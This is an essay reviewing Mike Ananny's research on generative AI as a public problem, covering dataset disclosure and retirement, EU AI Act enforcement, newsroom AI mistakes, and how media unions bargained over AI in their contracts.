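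With these powers, the Commission is more like the restaurant inspector than the diner. It has experts and legal sanctions, so the public does not have to do all the checking, and a company cannot simply wait for the embarrassment to pass. But the powers to inspect general-purpose models would not cover the warehouse chain's filter. Hiring software comes under the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, which the EU has postponed until 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

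The disclosures required by law may also leave out information people need. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which cites Ananny and Crawford, examines laws that require developers to describe their training data, including the AI Act and a Californian statute. A novelist might learn from a summary that a model was trained on copyrighted books, but she would need a way to search the data to find out whether her own novel was among them.

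Enforcement is also difficult. Nobody can tell by questioning a model whether the people in its training data consented, so regulators may depend on complaints from workers or suppliers who know that a disclosure is false. The Commission's new powers could help with false disclosures, but they will not help the novelist unless lawmakers also require developers to answer searches like hers. Shen and colleagues add that even an accurate disclosure may not change what developers do or what the public understands.

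### Retiring a dataset

Ananny and Crawford's later work on datasets still relies on documentation. Their 2021 paper describes zombie datasets, which stay in use after their makers withdraw them. With Luccioni, Schultz and other colleagues, they developed it into a 2022 framework for retiring datasets.

*A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025), a new posting of the guide that Ciston wrote for Knowing Machines, summarises the procedure for retiring a dataset. Those who retire one should publish their reasons and a timeline, and explain how they will remove it and limit any damage. They should let people who still use it appeal, and set rules for later access, usually only for research, legal or historical purposes. They should also ask researchers who publish later papers to confirm that they have not used the retired version.

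The procedure lets particular people act on the information. A researcher who depends on the dataset can appeal, and a journal editor can query a paper whose authors will not confirm which version they used. The timeline and access rules also allow for change, which a single published description cannot. The check on new papers is the weak point, because it depends on authors telling the truth and editors caring whether they do.

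*Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) reports that retired datasets turn up even in peer-reviewed papers. It recommends that online dataset archives collect a standard retirement report from each dataset's makers and keep it on a permanent page for that dataset. Sometimes nobody is left to write the report. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025), which cites the 2022 framework, deals with the standard tests that developers use to compare AI systems. Some makers have abandoned their tests, and the paper proposes letting government agencies, industry groups or public-interest organisations retire such tests and keep public lists of them.

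## Generative AI as a problem for the public

The procedure for retiring a dataset involves its makers, the researchers who use it and the editors who publish their papers, but Ananny thinks generative AI needs attention from a much wider group. His reason comes from the American philosopher and educator John Dewey, who observed nearly a century ago that people's dealings can have "indirect consequences" for others who had no part in them. Suppose a tannery sells leather to a shoemaker and empties its vats into a river. The villagers downstream then have what Dewey called a public problem. They can each buy a water filter, but the river will stay dirty until they find one another, agree on the cause and set up a lasting way to look after it.

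### A language for shared problems

Ananny applies the idea in *To Reckon with Generative AI, Make It a Public Problem*, a short essay for the Winter 2024 issue of *Issues in Science and Technology*. His examples of public problems include polluted water, global warming and childhood education. He adds generative AI because he thinks it is becoming a language in which people learn about all the others. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain climate change gets what he calls a "statistically acceptable account of a public problem", meaning an answer that fits the patterns in the model's training data.

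An answer like that can be accurate and still affect what people do next. Suppose a river floods a town and a thousand residents ask a chatbot why. If most of the answers describe the heavy rain and few mention that the council allowed building on the flood plain, many residents will blame bad luck. Each sees only one answer, so they may never discover that they have a complaint in common. Ananny gives no figures for how many people use AI this way, but the habit has spread since he wrote. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report* for 2026 found that people increasingly get their news and information through AI, according to the Ethical Journalism Network (2026).

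Ananny also argues that when chatbots invent facts or credit work to the wrong author, people start to doubt other media, including media that got the facts right. He does not measure this effect in the essay. A similar concern arose in January 2025, when a technical fault sent false fire evacuation alerts to phones in Los Angeles and officials feared that residents would ignore the next real alert. Ananny and Hudson (2025) mention the alerts in *Oops?*, where they introduce a collection of essays on technical failures. They distinguish errors that need only a one-off repair from public problems, which persist, affect many people and require audits and binding decisions about who is responsible.

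Ananny develops the argument for scholars in *Making Generative Artificial Intelligence a Public Problem* (2024), an article in *Javnost – The Public* built around three scenes of AI failure. He begins by observing that people are plainly excited or worried about generative AI, but that it is less clear whether, or how, it is a public problem. On Dewey's account, worry would not make it one unless people also saw that they share the consequences.

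### When newsrooms get it wrong

Ananny collected several newsroom failures to learn from in a May 2024 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Recursive press freedom as the capacity to control and learn from mistakes*. The German magazine *Die Aktuelle* ran an AI-generated "interview" with the racing driver Michael Schumacher without telling readers it was fake, then fired its editor-in-chief. The newspaper chain Gannett published an AI-written report on a school football match with placeholders where the teams' mascots should have been. *Sports Illustrated* published stories under the names of journalists who did not exist, then blamed an outside supplier.

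In each of these cases, a publisher could have checked the copy. *The Guardian* had less control when ChatGPT made up plausible news stories and attributed them to the paper, because it could not correct answers the chatbot had already given. Of his examples, this one best supports the claim that AI errors can damage trust in media that did nothing wrong.

Newspapers made many mistakes before they used chatbots. Ananny cites a survey of 4,800 people quoted or used as sources in news stories, 61 per cent of whom said the stories contained errors. Publishers corrected only a small fraction of their mistakes, so the rest stayed in archives that AI companies now value as training data. Ananny accepts that any one old mistake is very unlikely to resurface in a chatbot's answer. Outdated assumptions may be harder to remove because they run through thousands of stories. *The New York Times*, for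 example, long refused to call women anything but "Miss" or "Mrs." Researchers regularly use a collection of some 1.8 million of its documents from 1987 to 2007 to train AI systems to summarise news.

As a remedy, he proposes "recursive press freedom", the press's ability to understand the systems it depends on and to change or reject them without relying on outsiders. A newsroom with this freedom would know what its model was trained on, who was responsible for fixing it and when to stop using it. He acknowledges that few small newsrooms can afford to build their own AI. Taken literally, his standard would therefore leave most of the press unfree. It makes more sense as a goal that newsrooms could pursue together, for example by sharing tools or bargaining jointly with suppliers.

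### Existential risk and who should manage it

In the *Issues* essay, Ananny tells readers to reject the claim, which he attributes to technology companies and AI "godfathers", that generative AI is "both an existential threat and a problem that only technologists ...". An existential threat is one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. Readers can reject the combined claim without denying that AI could be such a threat, because rejecting either part is enough.

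His argument concerns only the second claim. He says that private companies and self-appointed caretakers should not manage a public problem on their own timetable with knowledge they keep to themselves. When the journal promoted the essay in *Coping With How AI Is Changing Life* (2024), it likewise mentioned only his objection to leaving AI to technologists. He does write that a public problem is more than a "moral panic", which suggests some impatience with the alarm, but he does not estimate the chance of a catastrophe or argue that one is impossible.

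Somebody who takes existential risk seriously could therefore agree with Ananny about control. If an AI system caused a catastrophe, people who had never used it or heard of its maker would suffer along with everyone else, which is as clear a case of indirect consequences as any. Governments have begun to treat severe risks in this way. In August 2026, for example, the European Commission gained powers that cover the large-scale "systemic" risks of the most capable models. The developers still do much of the technical work, but a public authority can now overrule them.

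The Knight Institute's *Experimental publics* uses Dewey's ideas to examine red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make an AI system misbehave. Red-teaming began as work for cybersecurity specialists but increasingly draws on the wider public's knowledge and experience. A nurse might notice dangerous medical advice that a programmer would miss. She would be much less help in judging whether a model could guide somebody through making a pathogen, and publishing that test could be dangerous. For risks like that, specialists would do the testing, and public control would have to mean deciding how much risk is acceptable, who runs the tests and what happens after a bad result.

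Ananny has continued to argue for public control of generative AI. In December 2024 he gave a lecture called *Stabilising Generative AI as a Public Concern* in a University of Amsterdam seminar series. The announcement for his April 2026 talk at the University of Washington describes his complaint that people often discuss generative AI as a vague abstraction instead of a set of concrete systems with real consequences. On this view, vagueness makes it harder to hold anybody accountable. The complaint applies both to companies that promise miracles and to people who predict doom, although a forecast of catastrophe can specify which system would fail and how.

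### What newsrooms did with AI in 2022 and 2023

Ananny and Jake Karr, a New York University lawyer, study concrete uses of generative AI in synthetic media, meaning content made wholly or partly by generative AI. In a 2023 post listed on the Knowing Machines page *Synthetic Media Media*, they call generative AI the biggest threat to press freedom in decades. They argue that news organisations already depend on technology companies to distribute the news and may soon depend on them to create it.

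For their first study of newsrooms, which Knowing Machines summarises as an unpublished article, they gathered hundreds of articles in which journalists discussed generative AI and read 40 of them closely. They also read 36 policies and guidelines from news organisations and, at the first stage, interviewed seven people, including journalists, product managers and media lawyers.

Ananny described the results on the Engelberg Center's podcast. He and Karr found that journalists mostly used AI for tasks readers never see, such as transcribing and translating interviews, finding sources, drafting questions and summarising meetings, and they had not seen a flood of false news. Ananny thinks the dull tasks deserve attention because they involve judgment. If the software transcribes an unusual phrase wrongly and nobody checks the recording, the most important thing a source said may be left out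 of the story. A reporter who skims a transcript also spends less time with the interview than one who typed it out.

Some of the journalists wanted to tell readers about every use of AI, while others pointed out that newsrooms have never listed all the tools behind a story. Disclosure has the limits Ananny and Crawford described, since a reader who learns that software transcribed an interview still cannot check the transcript. Rules about AI can also be hard to enforce. The publishing site Medium at first said it would not publish AI-generated work. A few months later it admitted that it could not reliably identify such work, and said it would instead not promote anything it believed to be synthetic.

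The study supports some of these findings better than others. Interviews are a good way to learn what a newsroom does behind the scenes, but seven are too few to show how common a practice is. Policies show what managers allowed, which may differ from what their staff did. The claim about false news is the weakest, because Ananny and Karr looked mostly at large, mainstream organisations, and a flood of fake stories would be more likely to come from spam sites and propagandists, which the study did not cover.

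The findings also describe 2022 and 2023, and newsroom use has since moved well beyond background tasks. Gretel Kahn reports in the Reuters Institute's *Like nailing jell-o to a wall*, published in April 2026, that AI now writes and edits articles and makes podcasts with artificial hosts. An editor at *Fortune* used it to produce more than 600 stories. The local news publisher Newsquest in Britain and Mediahuis in Belgium are trying to raise their output with AI and AI-assisted reporters. In 2023 Ananny expected a widening grey area rather than a single moment when journalism would stop being human-made. These examples fit that expectation, but they don't show how much of the news AI now writes.

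### What the unions wanted

Ananny had said on the podcast that he hoped to help media unions think about AI, and his next study with Karr was about them. *How Media Unions Stabilize Technological Hype* (Ananny and Karr, 2025) examines how organised journalists respond to a much-hyped technology from outside their newsrooms. To "stabilise" such a technology means to settle, at least for a while, what it is for and what limits apply to it, as a contract does when it specifies who may use AI for which jobs.

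They collected 49 American sources dated between April 2022 and July 2024: 12 press articles, 23 union statements and 14 contracts or contract extracts. Each separately labelled passages using a shared list of 58 codes, and they then compared results. They identified six main concerns.

| Concern | Example from the sources |
|---|---|
| Publishers decide when to adopt AI and how fast | If Ziff Davis adopts generative AI tools, union members get a seat on the committee that discusses them |
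| Managers are secretive about AI, and staff do not trust them | *The Onion* must give 20 days' notice before changing its AI policy |
| Journalists ensure quality, so they should decide whether to use AI | CNET's union sought a right to refuse AI without punishment |
| AI is too unreliable and unaccountable to replace journalists | Contracts at the Associated Press and MinnPost hold journalists responsible for accuracy |
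| Journalists should control their work and identities | Dow Jones needs an employee's consent to use their voice recordings for AI-generated speech |
| Bargaining is necessary but not enough | Unions also asked Congress and federal labour officials to act |

The automation of journalists' jobs came up more than any other problem. Unions said it threatened accuracy as well as pay, because an editor can question a reporter about a mistake but cannot hold a chatbot responsible for one.

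Ananny and Karr expected to find three other concerns that hardly appeared: the water and energy that AI consumes, the people who label and clean its training data, and how working with AI might affect journalists' stress and enjoyment of their jobs. Only a union for freelancers mentioned the data workers. Union members may still care about these subjects. A newspaper's contract can require notice before managers introduce a tool, but it has little power over a data centre in another state. Ananny and Karr leave open whether unions lacked interest or expertise, or put more urgent problems first.

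Union statements are also bargaining documents, so they show what organisers were prepared to demand in public. The contracts show what publishers agreed to, but not whether they keep their promises. Neither source shows what most journalists think, because only about one in six American journalists belonged to a union in 2022, and Ananny and Karr selected sources from unions that had already taken up AI.

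### How the protections have fared

In early 2025, journalists at ABC News ratified a three-year contract that met several of the demands. The company may not lay off current employees because of generative AI. It must warn the union before introducing AI systems, negotiate over their effects and meet the union twice a year to discuss them. The journalists' union, the Writers Guild of America East, called the deal a "precedent setting win", as the Columbia Journalism Review reported alongside its account of Ananny and Karr's study. But because the promise about layoffs covers only current employees, the company could keep it and still hire fewer journalists.

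A dispute at Politico shows how long it can take to enforce a union contract's limits on AI. The contract required 60 days' notice, bargaining and human oversight before the company used AI in certain ways. In 2024 Politico launched AI-written live summaries of the Democratic convention and a tool that generated reports for subscribers. The union filed grievances that August, and Politico used the summaries again at the autumn's vice-presidential debate. In November 2025, fifteen months after the grievances, an arbitrator ruled that both products broke the contract, as the union announced in the NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025). By May 2026 the company had agreed to shut both of them down, according to the NewsGuild.

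Other disputes were still unresolved when Kahn reported on them in April 2026. ProPublica journalists, who wanted a contract that banned AI-related layoffs, had gone on strike for 24 hours after more than two years of talks failed to produce one. At the Associated Press, more than 120 staff had received buyout offers as the company turned towards AI and video. Since employees can refuse a buyout, a company might shrink its newsroom this way without breaking a rule against replacing people with AI. Job losses from AI still seemed limited, as about two-thirds of the media managers in a Reuters Institute survey said it had not led them to cut any jobs.

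Unions at the *Miami Herald*, the *Sacramento Bee* and the *Kansas City Star* had filed grievances against the papers' owner, McClatchy, over a tool that summarises reporters' stories and rewrites them for different audiences. McClatchy's managers call it a writing partner. The journalists say their names appear on work they did not agree to, and that readers are not told. Readers have no contract with the company and no part in its negotiations with the unions. When managers at the technology site Gizmodo used AI, its union asked the public not to click on stories with a "bot" byline. McClatchy's readers could not boycott AI-written stories in this way, because those stories carry a person's byline.
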